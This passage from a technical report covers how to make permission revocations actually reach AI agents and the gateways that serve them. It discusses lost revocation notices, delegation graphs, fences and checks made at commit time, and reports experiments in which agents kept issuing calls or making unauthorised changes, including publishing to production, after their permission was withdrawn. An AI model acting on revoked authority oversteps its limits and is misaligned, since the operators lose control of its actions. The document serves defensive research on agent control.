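The table uses the same two-hour partition as before, which cuts off replica C just before R1. The replica receives one refund request a minute, each for up to $500, and has a full lease or budget when the connection fails.

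| Rule at the gateway in Asia | Refunds it can still admit | Largest forbidden payout | Customers left waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every refund, fail closed | 0 | $0 | 120 |
| 60-second lease | 1 | $500 | 119 |
| Budget of 50, no expiry | 50 | $25,000 | 70 |
| Broadcast alone | 120 | $60,000 | 0 |

Parakhin assigns broadcast to financial operations, where it did best in the simulation. But the formula for broadcast includes network delay, which during a partition lasts as long as the partition. Gray and Cheriton's original lease design suits refunds better. It notifies every leaseholder, which usually stops the old permission within moments, and relies on expiry only for leaseholders that don't reply.

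The shop would keep customers waiting during every long outage, but forbidden payouts happen only when a revocation and an outage coincide. A lease of several minutes could cost the shop less if the replica handles $50 refunds and rarely loses its connection.

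## Revocation messages that are lost on the way

Under a lease design like Gray and Cheriton's, the ordering service sends every gateway a notice of R1 and waits for a gateway's lease to expire only if that gateway doesn't reply. Most revocations therefore depend on the notice. It can get lost even when every program follows the current standards, and the sender can still receive a confirmation for it.

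### How a notice travels

A security event token is a message reporting an event that matters for security, such as the end of a login session. *Security Event Token (SET)* (Hunt, 2018) defines its format. *OpenID Shared Signals Framework Specification 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Cappalli and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a transmitter sends a stream of these tokens to a receiver. The receiver chooses which kinds of event it wants, and about which people, devices or programs. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines events for changes in access. Biometric Update's *OpenID approves 3 standards for sharing real-time digital identity security signals* reports that both specifications are now final.

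In the shop, the ordering service could run the transmitter, and each region could have a receiver that passes events to its gateway. Two kinds of event could carry R1:

- `session-revoked` ends a whole session, so the agent would lose its right to look up delivery dates along with its refund right. The event can identify one session or describe several, for example every session of a certain user on a certain device. The time of the revocation is optional.
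- `token-claims-change` gives the new value of something recorded in a token, such as a refund limit of $0.

The second suits R1 better, but support for it may vary between products. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) sets minimum features for products that exchange these events. Its use cases cover revoked sessions, changed credentials and changes in a device's compliance, so a product could meet that minimum and still ignore a new refund limit.

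Even a receiver that understands the event doesn't have to act on it. Tulshibagwale and colleagues let each deployment decide whether an event is only informational or must be enforced. So the shop and its payment company would have to agree beforehand that R1 stops refunds.

### Push and poll delivery

With push delivery, the transmitter sends each event as soon as it can. Backman, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Push-Based Security Event Token (SET) Delivery Using HTTP*, specify the exchange:

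1. The transmitter sends the event in a web request.
2. The receiver checks that the event is authentic, that it is an intended recipient, and that it accepts events from this source.
3. The receiver stores the event.
4. The receiver replies with status code 202, "Accepted".

The receiver should reply as soon as it has stored the event, so that the transmitter doesn't have to wait. A 202 reply to R1 therefore means only that the receiver has stored the event, and the gateway may still be admitting refunds. After this reply, the receiver can't rely on the transmitter to send R1 again. If the receiver then loses its copy, there may be no component responsible for replacing it.

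If no reply arrives, the transmitter can't tell whether the request or the reply got lost. Backman and colleagues leave the next step to whoever builds the system. The transmitter may send the event again, assume that it arrived, or put it in a "dead letter queue" for a person to examine. For R1, the shop should keep retrying and alert a person if the retries keep failing. If it assumed that R1 had arrived, the refund right could stay in force indefinitely.

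With poll delivery, the receiver requests events from the transmitter. In *Poll-Based Security Event Token (SET) Delivery Using HTTP* (Backman, Jones and colleagues, 2020), the transmitter keeps a queue of events, and the receiver acknowledges them by their identifiers in a later request. The receiver can poll at regular intervals or leave a request open until an event is available. A receiver that polls every 10 seconds would learn of R1 after 5 seconds on average, plus the time the messages take.

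Polling also recovers from short outages, since the events wait in the queue. But the transmitter may discard events that go uncollected for too long or take up too much space. After a two-hour partition, an empty reply could mean that nothing happened or that the transmitter deleted R1. The receiver should therefore fetch the current permissions before its gateway resumes refunds.

### Streams that stop

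A Shared Signals stream can be enabled, paused or disabled. The transmitter should hold events for later while the stream is paused, though it may drop some, and it holds none while the stream is disabled. If the transmitter itself decides to pause or disable a stream, it must first send the receiver a notice, which could also get lost.

A transmitter may also set an inactivity timeout, after which it can pause, disable or delete the stream. For a push stream, only calls to the transmitter's management interface count as activity. A receiver that correctly answers every push could still time out if it never calls that interface.

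Permission changes are rare, so a receiver that gets no messages for a day can't distinguish a quiet stream from a broken one. It can request a verification event, which is a test message sent through the same stream. The request also counts as activity and restarts the timeout. But Tulshibagwale and colleagues warn that the test message may arrive in any order relative to the queued events. Its arrival shows that the stream works, but R1 could still be queued or missing.

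### Events out of order

Hunt defines no way to put several events in order and warns that timestamps alone can't do so, because clocks differ. Two revocations that permanently cancel different tokens can arrive in either order, but the order matters for G1 and R1 because they change the same refund limit.

The delivery methods don't solve this. If the transmitter has to retry R1, G2 can arrive first. When a polling receiver limits the number of events in a reply, the transmitter doesn't have to send the oldest first. The Shared Signals Framework has an ordering rule for events held during a pause. If several concern the same person or program, the transmitter must send them in the order it generated them, or send only the latest if the earlier ones no longer matter. That rule doesn't cover an event that arrives late because its first push failed.

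A late revocation can also withdraw too much. In Hunt's example, a user has to log out and log in again, and the logout notice arrives just as the new session begins, so the receiver ends the new session by mistake. In the shop, R1 could end a session that the agent had started under G2's $50 limit. Hunt suggests naming the session to revoke, or allowing sessions that began after the stated logout time. Naming the session is safer because it doesn't depend on clocks.

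### OAuth revocation

Many programs hold tokens issued under OAuth, a standard that lets a program act on somebody's behalf without that person's password. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, by Liu, Yu and Zhang, points out that the 2013 OAuth revocation standard (RFC 7009) already acknowledges that a revocation may reach some servers later than others. Whether a token stops working immediately depends on how the servers that accept it interact with its issuer. A gateway that checks every token with the issuer can detect the revocation at the next call, but one that checks only the token's signature and expiry time will keep accepting the token until it receives a revocation notice or the token expires.

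A 2026 draft called Global Token Revocation separates accepting a revocation request from completing it, and lets the issuer send a notice of completion. A request is complete once the issuer has revoked the tokens and required a new login, even if no gateway has confirmed receiving the revocation.

### Repairs for lost and late notices

The shop can add the missing guarantees itself. Suppose again that G1 is entry 1 in the permission log, R1 entry 2 and G2 entry 3.

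**Durable queues.** If the ordering service commits R1 and crashes before it queues the notices, no gateway will receive notice of R1. The shop can avoid this by using the permission log as the queue. For each gateway, the service stores the number of the last entry the gateway has confirmed, and after a restart it continues from the next entry. The receiver also needs a queue on disk, where it should keep R1 until the gateway confirms that R1 has been applied. If the receiver deleted R1 after sending its own reply, a break in the last link could lose the revocation.

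If one attempt in ten fails and the failures are independent, four attempts all fail once in 10,000 cases. During a network partition every attempt fails, so the service should keep retrying until one succeeds. Some retries will deliver duplicates. Backman and colleagues require the receiver to answer a duplicate as if it were new, so that a transmitter that missed the first reply gets another. The gateway must not apply the duplicate, because repeating an order to withdraw every refund right could also withdraw the later grant G2. A careless retry in Raft can likewise apply a command twice. A gateway that has applied entry 3 can safely acknowledge any copy of entry 2 without applying it.

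If entry 3 arrives before entry 2, the gateway should stop admitting refunds, request the missing entry and apply it before G2. Hunt suggests putting a counter in the event's transaction field, but the Shared Signals Framework allows events with the same cause to share one value in that field. The shop could instead put the entry number in a separate field, which the framework permits.

If a gateway receives only part of the log, the entry numbers it receives will have gaps even when no message is lost. For example, if entries 4 to 9 concern other agents, the gateway's next message after entry 3 might be entry 10. Each message should therefore include the number of the previous entry sent to that gateway. If entry 10 is marked as following entry 3, the gateway can check that it has not missed a message between them.

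The gateway can't use sequence numbers to detect that the latest message was lost until a later message arrives. If R1 is lost and no permission changes for a week, the gateway sees no gap during that time.

The gateway has to remember R1 after applying it, because a delayed copy of G1 can still arrive. If the gateway had deleted all record of the refund right, G1 would look like a new grant and restore the $500 limit. Event tokens can't prevent this by expiring, because Tulshibagwale and colleagues forbid an expiry time in them. Where all changes come from the numbered log, the gateway only needs to remember the number of the last entry it applied, and it can reject G1 because G1's number is lower.

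If an agent presents a signed copy of G1 with each call, the gateway has to check the copy against R1, which it must keep until G1 expires, plus an allowance for clock error. If G1 never expires, the gateway can instead keep a fence for each agent and right, with the entry number as the epoch. R1 would raise the epoch for this agent's refund right to 2. A gateway restored from an old backup may have lost these records, so it should fetch the current ones before it admits any calls.

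**Comparison of full state.** A faulty gateway program might skip R1 but still record entry 2 as applied, leaving it with the correct sequence number but the wrong permissions. To find such errors, the gateway can send its last entry number and a digest of its permission table once a minute. The ordering service calculates the digest the table should have at that entry and sends a fresh copy of the table if the two differ. Both digests must refer to the same entry, or an ordinary delay could look like a fault.

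**Heartbeats.** The ordering service can send each gateway a heartbeat every 10 seconds with the number of the latest log entry. If R1 is lost but the next heartbeat arrives, the gateway detects that it has entry 1 while the log is at entry 2, and can stop refunds within about 10 seconds. If the heartbeats stop too, the gateway fails closed after a set time, as it would if a lease expired.

A shorter limit stops refunds sooner but causes more false alarms. Suppose the service sends 8,640 heartbeats a day and 1% of them get lost independently. With a limit of two missed heartbeats, a gateway would stop needlessly almost once a day. With a limit of three, it would do so about once every 116 days, because the probability of three consecutive losses is one in a million. The shop could accept 30 seconds of possible refunds to avoid the daily interruptions.

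The heartbeat must travel from the ordering service to the gateway itself. If the receiver answers on the gateway's behalf, a broken connection between the receiver and the gateway will go unnoticed. Heartbeats also need increasing sequence numbers or some other proof that they are new, so that an attacker can't keep a gateway open by replaying an old one.

### Six stages from record to effect

Liu, Yu and Zhang divide a revocation into six stages, which they call C0 to C5. The table applies them to R1.

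| Stage | What has happened | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation | R1 is entry 2 in the permission log |
| C1 | The transmitter has stored the event in its queue | The notices are ready to send |
| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged delivery | The receiver in North America has replied with code 202 |
| C3 | The receiver has verified and stored the event | R1 is on that receiver's disk |
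| C4 | Every gateway has stored the refusal and returned a receipt | All three gateways refuse refunds under G1 |
| C5 | No forbidden effect occurs during a set observation period | The payment records show no such refund |

With push delivery, a receiver that follows the standard stores the event before it replies, so its 202 reply implies C3 as well as C2.

Let e be the permission, G(e) the set of gateways that may accept it, and W the observation period. The revocation is complete if

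Complete(e, W) = C0(e) and, for every gateway g in G(e), C4(g, e) and C5(g, e, W)

C1 to C3 don't appear in the formula. They show progress, but R1 could have reached a gateway by another route, such as a phone call to its operator.

### Why delivery can't prove completion

Liu, Yu and Zhang prove that no method can reliably establish completion from evidence that ends at C3. Their argument compares two cases, here applied to two mornings at the shop:

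- On Monday, all three gateways receive R1 and refuse every refund.
- On Tuesday, the link between the receiver in North America and its gateway fails after the receiver has stored R1. The gateway admits one $400 refund, and the payment service pays it.

The records of C0 to C3 are identical on both mornings. The ordering service has committed R1, the transmitter has queued it, and all three receivers have acknowledged and stored it. A program that reads only these records must give the same answer both times, so it will be wrong on Tuesday if it reports that the revocation is complete, and wrong on Monday if it reports that it is incomplete.

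The two cases differ only after C3, so more detailed delivery records wouldn't help. The program needs evidence from the gateways and the payment service, or an additional assumption. For example, if the shop knows that every gateway fails closed within 30 seconds of its last heartbeat, it doesn't need a receipt to rule out new refunds after that time.

Even a receipt from every gateway doesn't show that the revocation is complete, since a gateway may have admitted a refund before it applied R1. Liu, Yu and Zhang compared three rules on eight test cases, only one of which was a complete revocation. A rule that accepted C3 as completion was wrong in the other seven, and one that accepted C4 was wrong in five. In three of those five, a forbidden effect had already occurred, and in the other two, the observation period was still open or the records of effects were missing. The full rule made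 no errors, but the researchers chose the cases and used that rule to define the correct answers. The counts therefore illustrate the kinds of mistake but don't estimate how often they happen.

### Sixteen machines and one blocked link

To test the gap between C3 and C4 with working software, Liu, Yu and Zhang rented 16 machines from AWS. Eight ran tool gateways. The others ran Keycloak, an open-source identity server, and its database, two receivers, a file service, a database service, a program that made the calls, and a program that introduced the fault. Each receiver was responsible for four gateways.

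In each phase, the researchers created a Keycloak session, ended it, and waited for the gateways to reach the expected state. They then made 225 calls under the revoked permission, 112 to write files and 113 to write database rows. They counted the effects by inspecting the files and rows directly, so they could catch a mistake even if a gateway didn't report it.

The fault was a network rule on receiver B that blocked its messages to the gateways. Keycloak could still reach receiver B, and the gateways could still accept calls and reach the file and database services. Each of the 30 blocks had a phase with normal delivery, a phase with the fault, and a phase after the researchers removed the fault. Half the blocks began with normal delivery and half with the fault. The table gives the totals.

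| Phase | Calls attempted | Calls admitted | Lasting effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal delivery | 6,750 | 0 | 0 |
| Receiver B's link blocked | 6,750 | 3,360 | 3,360 |
| Link restored | 6,750 | 0 | 0 |

In every faulty phase, receiver B acknowledged and stored the revocation, and its four gateways admitted all 112 of their calls, or 49.78% of the 225 calls. A second run on 16 newly set-up machines gave the same counts.

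The test's design fixed this share in advance. The researchers assigned the 225 calls to the eight gateways in turn, so one of receiver A's gateways got 29 calls and the other seven gateways got 28 each. Receiver B's four gateways therefore got 112 calls. If the fault had cut off only one of them, the share would have been 28/225, or 12.4%. With three equally busy gateways, losing one would expose a third of the calls.

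The figure describes what happens once this particular link has failed, not how often such links fail in practice, so repeating the block 60 times couldn't make it more general. Liu, Yu and Zhang make the same point, and they report the counts without a significance test because the result never varied.

The zeros under normal delivery come from calls that began only after the gateways had applied the revocation, so the test doesn't measure the ordinary revocation window. An agent working without a break could still have had some calls admitted during that window.

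The standard delivery signals looked normal throughout, even though the event was lost. This finding is more useful than the fact that the gateways kept the permission. The researchers wrote the gateways and receivers themselves, and a gateway that keeps a permission until it receives a revocation will keep it if none arrives. Retries from Keycloak wouldn't have helped, because it already had its 202 reply. A verification event would probably have succeeded too, since the path it tests was working. Polling wouldn't have returned the lost event, because Keycloak doesn't keep an event for collection after it has been acknowledged by push. A heartbeat from the issuer to the gateways, with a rule to fail closed, could have stopped the calls.

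The gap also appeared when the researchers replaced the gateways' decision software with Open Policy Agent, an independent policy engine, in a smaller test on one machine. They cut off the copy that controlled file writes, and it admitted all 112 file calls, while the other copy refused all 113 database calls.

### A live agent

The calls in the main test came from a fixed list. A real agent reacts to each result, so if a tool refuses a call, the agent might stop or try something else. Liu, Yu and Zhang therefore ran an existing test agent, based on the model GPT-4.1 mini, on ten file and database tasks. They revoked the agent's permission after its first tool call finished but before it saw the result.

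| | Revocation reached the gateways | Revocation stopped at the receivers |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 20 | 20 |
| Runs with later calls | 17 | 18 |
| Later calls | 31, all refused | 344, all admitted |
| Lasting effects | 0 | 145 |

The agent made about 2 later calls per run when the gateways refused them and about 19 when the gateways admitted them. The agent tended to stop soon after a refusal, while successful calls gave it results to continue with, so the comparison doesn't mean that the fault made forbidden calls 11 times as common.

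A missing revocation also didn't always cause harm. Of the 20 runs in the faulty condition, 16 produced lasting effects, two ended before making another call, and two made calls that changed nothing. In the shop, the last case would be an agent that loses its right to issue refunds but only looks up delivery dates.

The agent completed its task in only 4 of 60 runs, 20 of which had no revocation, so the test mostly shows how an agent behaves when it is struggling. GPT-4.1 mini is also old and small by current standards. A stronger model might make fewer calls because it finishes sooner, or many more because it keeps trying after a refusal.

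### Two hypotheses that failed

Liu, Yu and Zhang had also expected an independent repair path to reduce late calls with acceptable overhead. They simulated ten designs with 1,000 gateways and set the limits beforehand, including a maximum of 8.1 messages per gateway. In the repair design, the issuer sends notices directly, gateways can get missing ones from one another, and a readable log holds another copy. In the alternative shown in the table, each gateway polls a signed log every 10 seconds. An operator withholds messages from 20% or 50% of the gateways.

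| Design | Forbidden calls per gateway, 20% / 50% withheld | Messages per gateway, 20% / 50% withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Direct notices with repair | 0.88 / 1.66 | 8.0 / 9.5 |
| Polling a log | 50.5 / 50.5 | 6.0 / 6.0 |

The repair design met every limit at 20% loss but exceeded the message limit at 50% loss, so the hypothesis failed. The researchers chose that limit, and the shop might choose another. At 50% loss, repair needed 3.5 more messages per gateway than polling and prevented about 49 forbidden calls. If each call could be a $500 refund, the extra messages would be well worth sending.

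The other designs failed at 20%, partly because the researchers required explicit evidence of revocation. Designs based on expiring permissions or heartbeats produced no such evidence, although they can still stop an agent. Another design sent signed notices, repeated them after 1, 2 and 4 seconds, and offered a status check as a fallback, but it achieved only 80% completeness. A design that ran a check before every call, and refused the call if the check couldn't be completed, made 20% of legitimate service unavailable and used 600 messages per gateway. That might be acceptable for a few refunds but not for thousands of lookups. All ten designs were simplified models, so the results are not a ranking of actual products.

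The second hypothesis was that allocating protection according to risk would reduce harm by at least 30% compared with spreading it evenly. The researchers tested this on records from 204 runs of agent tasks. The risk-based method did slightly worse on both measures. The difference on the main measure of harm was 0.0875, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.28 to 0.53. Because this range includes both improvement and deterioration, the test doesn't show that the method is generally worse, but it gives the shop no reason to expect a 30% reduction.

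### What the console should report

A console that displays "revoked" after C0 or C2 combines several different situations. Liu, Yu and Zhang built a monitor that uses four results instead. For R1, they would mean:

- **Complete within the stated limits.** All three gateways have returned receipts, the observation period has ended, and the payment records show no forbidden refund.
- **Partially enforced.** At least one receipt is missing.
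- **Indeterminate.** The gateways have confirmed R1, but the evidence about payments is incomplete.
- **Violated.** A gateway admitted a forbidden refund, or the payment service paid one.

A violation stays on the record even if the last receipt arrives later. While any receipt is missing, the shop could hold new refunds or require a fresh permission check for each one. With eight gateways and 225 calls, the monitor typically took about 1.3 milliseconds to reach a result. Saving 1,024 gateway receipts one at a time took 3.8 seconds, so a large system would need to save them in batches.

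The shop has to decide when the observation period begins. Suppose the ordering service commits R1 at 10:00:02 and the gateway in North America admits its last refund under G1 at 10:00:08. If the period starts at the commit, that refund counts as a violation. If it starts at 10:00:09, once the gateway has begun to refuse calls, the revocation could count as complete even though the customer has the money. Starting at the commit is better for measuring losses, and starting later is better for checking that the gateways now work, so the console should show both results. Refunds that another service has already accepted need separate tracking.

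An observation period without refunds is weak evidence if no replica tried to make one. The live agent made no calls after the revocation in three of its runs with normal delivery, so the monitor had nothing to check. The shop could instead send a harmless test refund under G1 to each gateway and check that the gateway refuses it. Every gateway must be tested separately, since a refusal by the gateway in Europe doesn't show that the one in Asia would also refuse.

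Even then, the result covers only the gateways on the list, so an unregistered gateway could still let refunds through. The payment service can prevent this by rejecting requests from any gateway that isn't registered to receive revocations.

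## Delegated permissions and work already under way

By the time every gateway has confirmed R1, the agent may have passed its refund right to other agents and may have started refunds that are still waiting in a queue. The shop has to work out which of those agents lose the right and which of those refunds can still go through.

### Agents with more than one source of authority

An agent delegates a permission when it lets another agent use that permission. Suppose the support manager authorises agent A to issue refunds, and the warehouse manager authorises agent B to do the same. A and B are different programs, not replicas of one agent. Both delegate the permission to agent C, which handles payments for the whole shop, and C delegates it to agent D, which the payment company runs.

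- support manager → A → C → D
- warehouse manager → B → C → D

The support team then withdraws A's delegation to C. Under the rule proposed in *VERA*, this should remove exactly the agents whose every path back to a source of authority used that delegation. For a graph G and a set R of revoked delegations, those agents are

T(R, G) = reach(G) − reach(G − R)

Here reach(G) is the set of agents with a path from a source, and the minus sign means "without". All four agents have a path before the revocation. Revoking A → C removes no agents from the set, because C and D still have a path through B.

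Simpler rules can take the right away from too many agents or too few. A cascade, which takes it from the recipient and every agent below it, would take it from C and D and also stop the warehouse's refunds. A cascade that follows only the shop's own records can miss agents elsewhere. If B had never delegated to C, revoking A → C should take the right from both C and D, but D would keep it because the shop's records end at C.

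Counting C's remaining delegations isn't a safe substitute for tracing paths. If D had delegated the right back to C, C and D would each still hold a delegation from the other after A and B had withdrawn theirs. VERA assumes a graph without such loops and treats repeated work as a series of separate events, but it also reports loops in 29 of 47 workflow graphs extracted from public applications.

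The rule also assumes that one path is enough. If the shop required both managers' consent, it would need a different formula, one that removes C when either delegation is withdrawn. The rule applies to each permission separately. If A had passed on a $500 limit and B a $50 one, C would lose the $500 limit and keep the $50 one.

### Two revocations at the same moment

Now suppose both teams withdraw their delegations to C at once. The result depends on which graph the program uses for each calculation.

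| Calculation | Graph used | Agents removed |
|---|---|---|
| A → C alone | Original | None |
| B → C alone | Original | None |
| A → C, then B → C | Original, then the graph without A → C | None, then C and D |
| Both together | Original | C and D |

If a program makes the first two calculations separately and combines the results, it removes nobody, even though C no longer has any source of authority. Each calculation keeps C because of the delegation that the other revocation withdraws.

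The permission log prevents this error if the program applies each entry to the graph produced by the previous entry. Suppose entry 60 revokes A → C and entry 61 revokes B → C. C and D lose the right at entry 61. Swapping the two entries would give the same final result, as it would for any two removals. The order does matter when somebody adds a delegation to C at about the same time as an administrator issues the command "withdraw every delegation to C".

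VERA's designers tested the shortcut on 39,991 sets of two to four revocations in 200 random graphs. Combining separate results missed at least one agent in about 21% of the sets. Random graphs can't show how often this happens in real systems, but the designers also found the error in 8 of 33 pairs of delegations in the loop-free graphs from public applications. They expect the error mainly when an administrator withdraws several delegations together, for example after an attacker steals a key. Leaving agents with their permissions is especially harmful then.

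### Gateways that have read different parts of the log

Suppose the three gateways have received different parts of the log when C requests a refund.

| Gateway | Entries read | Does C have the right? |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | Up to 59 | Yes, through A or B |
| North America | Up to 60 | Yes, through B |
| Asia | Up to 61 | No |

Each gateway's answer is correct for the entries it has read. VERA's proof covers only those entries, so the gateways can still disagree. They can also wrongly refuse requests. If entry 62 gives C a new delegation, the gateway in Asia will refuse legitimate refunds until it reads that entry.

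Without entry numbers, the European gateway might receive only A's revocation and the North American gateway only B's. Each would find a remaining path and keep admitting C's refunds, even though neither team still supports C. With entry numbers, the North American gateway would detect the missing entry. If the warehouse belonged to another company with its own log, each answer would depend on positions in both logs.

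### Proofs, tests and the missing delivery

VERA lets a gateway check a list of removed agents without contacting a central service. The list comes with three kinds of signed evidence:

- **Survivors.** Each remaining agent has a signed path from a source of authority that includes no revoked delegation.
- **Removed agents.** Each has a signed list of all the delegations it has accepted. The gateway checks that every one of them is either revoked or comes from another removed agent.
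- **The roster.** A signed list names every agent that held the permission, so nobody can leave an agent out of both groups.

The second item stops a dishonest sender from hiding B → C to make C look cut off. Checking the evidence took about 46 milliseconds for 200 agents and 464 for 2,000, mostly because of the signatures. A gateway runs this check once for each revocation it receives, not at every call.

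The designers ran 25 workflow and input combinations in LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, and repeated each 20 times. Their software verified all 500 proofs and rejected all 500 revocations from unauthorised signers and all 260 attempts to leave out a delegation. In all 320 withdrawals where the recipient had another source of authority, VERA's rule preserved the shared agent, while a cascade removed it.

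The designers chose withdrawals that left a second path, so the 320 results follow from the rule and show that the software applies it correctly. The repeats were deterministic, so the 320 probably represent only 16 different withdrawals (320 / 20). A comparison over all 1,960 withdrawals is more informative about the shortcuts. The cascade removed the right agents in 35.7% of them, and a cascade limited to one organisation's records did so in 49.0%. Even these rates depend on workflows that the designers wrote.

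VERA does not cover the delivery of revocations, so a gateway that never receives entry 61 can verify a valid proof that C still has the right. To limit the damage, VERA suggests the same kind of bound as Parakhin's, the agent's speed multiplied by the delay. Here the delay includes both the time a revocation takes to arrive and how long a gateway may reuse a stored permission.

### A queued refund that survives three shutdown steps

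Suppose the shop withdraws the support manager's authority over refunds. C may keep working under the warehouse manager's authority, but it may also hold refunds that it or A started for the support team. Zhu and Wang give an example of such work, adapted here to the shop.

| Time | Event | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | A queues a $400 refund for C, and the payment service reserves the money | A message and a reservation |
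| 10:00:03 | A confirms that it has cancelled its task | The queue has already accepted the message |
| 10:00:04 | The shop revokes A's token | C has its own token |
| 10:00:05 | A's process exits | C is still running |
| 10:00:20 | C collects the message and turns the reservation into a payment | The customer has $400 |

The shop correctly observed that the cancellation had succeeded, the token had been revoked and the process had stopped, but none of these observations concerned the message.

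Removing C would stop the payment, but it would also stop the warehouse's refunds. If the shop leaves C in place and the gateway checks only whether C may issue refunds, the support team's refund goes through under the warehouse's authority. Zhu and Wang call this laundering.

One approach is to record the authority behind each job as well as each agent. Some jobs need authority from only one of the support manager and the warehouse manager, while others need it from both. The record shows which authority each job is using. When the support manager's authority ends, a job that relies on it can continue only after a fresh decision moves it to the warehouse manager's current authority. The move has to happen in one indivisible step, and it can't change the job or widen its effects. A job that needs both managers' authority can't be moved, so it has to stop.

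### Closing every route to an effect

Zhu and Wang's protocol ends one source of authority without stopping work that relies on another. In the shop it would take four steps:

1. **Retire the epoch.** The ledger raises the epoch of the support manager's authority from 1 to 2. In the same step, it fixes the list of services to check and messages to account for. Nobody can issue or delegate a permission under epoch 1 after that.
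2. **Install the fences.** Each service that can cause an effect starts refusing requests under epoch 1. It also identifies what it accepted before its fence and issues a receipt for each item.
3. **Account for the work.** Every queued job, scheduled task, reservation and message must reach a final state. The service may have finished it, refused it or let it expire, or a fresh decision may have moved it to another authority.
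4. **Combine the reports.** Each service signs a report, and a separate program checks that the reports fit together.

LogAct's fence lets every reader of one agent's log ignore a Driver that has been replaced. The fences discussed here have to work at several outside services that share no log, so each service orders requests only against its own fence.

Step 3 needs care because every service can truthfully report that it has no work left while a message is travelling between two of them. The first service checks after sending the message, and the second checks before receiving it. The protocol therefore gives each message an identifier and requires that

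messages sent = messages listed in step 1 = messages with a final outcome

The program compares identifiers rather than totals. If it only counted messages, one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out.

It then returns one of three verdicts:

- **Quiescent.** Every fence is in place, every piece of work has a final outcome, and no service can accept anything more under epoch 1.
- **Not quiescent.** The program has found a specific problem, such as an open job or a payment that a service accepted after its fence.
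- **Indeterminate.** The program has found no such problem, but some evidence is missing or contradictory.

A known problem takes priority over missing evidence. If one service is unreachable and another still has an open refund, the verdict is "not quiescent", so the administrator knows there is work to stop.

Whether the customer receives the $400 depends on when the payment service installs the fence. If the service installs it at 10:00:10, it refuses C's request at 10:00:20. If it installs the fence at 10:00:30, the customer already has the money, and the service issues a receipt for that payment. The program can still return "quiescent" in the second case, because the verdict means that no further payments can occur and earlier ones are accounted for, not that no money left after the revocation. Recovering the $400 would be a separate task that needs its own permission.

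### What the 17 tests cover

Zhu and Wang tested the protocol on 17 cases. In seven, they measured whether a local service would accept an effect that a worker process had scheduled before the controller intervened.

| Controller's action | Runs | Late effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the task only | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Retired the epoch without a fence | 1 | Accepted |
| Retired the epoch and installed a fence | 2 | Refused in both |
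| Did both, then reloaded the ledger after a restart | 1 | Refused |
| Did both while another process held an old copy of the ledger | 1 | Refused |

In each of the first three rows, the worker had scheduled the same kind of effect, and only the fence stopped it. The other ten cases included open jobs, missing fences, repeated requests and jobs that moved to another authority. All 17 gave the outcome that Zhu and Wang had specified. A separately written checker agreed with every result and rejected 44 records that the researchers had altered to hide a violation.

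The effects in the tests were harmless entries in a local file, and the software contacted no real queue, cloud service or payment company. The tests therefore support the logic of the protocol, but they can't show how many providers could install such a fence or supply the receipts.

The case in the last row of the table is the most similar to a replica with an outdated record. The service refused the effect because the other process had to reload the shared ledger under a lock before it could act. A replica on another continent may be unable to reach such a ledger, so the shop would have to rely on the fence at the payment service.

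A fence also has to come late enough in the service's own processing. *When Does Authorization End?* (2026) examines this in Kafka, a system that stores streams of messages. Its central finding is that work the service has already admitted can still produce a forbidden effect, even when every permission record is up to date. A proof that covers only the steps before Kafka appends a message to its log can be correct about those steps and still miss that effect. The remedy was to block new uses of the revoked authority and wait for earlier requests to finish before declaring the authority closed. Unrelated work could continue in the meantime.

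### Checks at the moment of commitment

Draining takes time, but the shop can avoid part of it if the payment service checks the permission in the same indivisible step as the payment. The service must confirm that a single delegation is both valid and allows the full amount. Suppose A's delegation with the $500 limit is revoked and B's with the $50 limit is still valid. If the service checks separately whether C has any valid delegation and whether any delegation allows $400, both checks pass, even though no valid delegation allows a $400 refund.

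Santos-Grueiro describes the same error with changing records. Approval 3 covers version 7 of a support ticket. Somebody updates the ticket to version 8, and the approver issues approval 4 for the new version, then revokes that approval. Approval 3 is still active and approval 4 matches the current version, so a check that examines these facts separately would allow the change. Santos-Grueiro requires at least one approval to satisfy every condition by itself. An outdated approval then does not block the change if another approval satisfies them all.

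The service still needs an exact record of what the approver agreed to. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 repaired flaws in three agent products where an approval didn't cover the action that followed. In 12, the product did more than the approval allowed even though nothing had changed in between, so revocation messages alone would not have fixed them. In the other five, something changed after the approval, such as the content of an approved script.

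The shop could instead tell the agent to act only while its approval and the approval's conditions still hold. Santos-Grueiro tested this instruction on 18 tasks, with two changes to each. During a task, somebody withdrew the approval or changed a fact that it depended on. The table shows how many of the 36 runs ended with the agent completing an unauthorised change at a service without protection.

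| Model | No notice | Notice sent | Status tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |

A fifth model, Claude Fable 5, isn't in the table because its provider refused many of the runs. Of the runs it answered, it made unauthorised changes in 17 of the 22 without a notice and in none of the 23 with one.

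Notices helped every model, but they can't stop a request that an agent has already sent. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures, the agent had sent the change together with the preparatory step, before the notice could arrive. The status tool helped much less, because most models seldom used it after the change. The shop should therefore notify its agents and also enforce the revocation at the service.

An agent that is refused permission for one action can still continue the task another way. In another test, agents had to repair a program and publish it to production, but their permission to publish there was revoked without notice before they did so. With no permission check at publication, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 published to production in all 12 runs. With the check, they never did, and in 11 of the 12 runs they published to a test area for which they had separate permission.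 The instructions had named that alternative, so the result doesn't show that agents would find one on their own.

*Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) combines this kind of check with the rule for delegations. Its design repeats the permission checks at the instant an action takes effect. A fence raises the epoch and disables the old handles through which agents use a resource, along with anything derived from them that no longer has a valid basis. If C had used its refund right to open an account with a courier, the fence would have to cover that account too.

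### Replicas restored from an old copy

Suppose the replica in Asia fails, and the shop restores it from a backup made while G1 was in force. The replica's record again allows refunds of $500. Any gateway that enforces the current epoch will refuse them, but the backup can also restore other outdated state along with the old limit.

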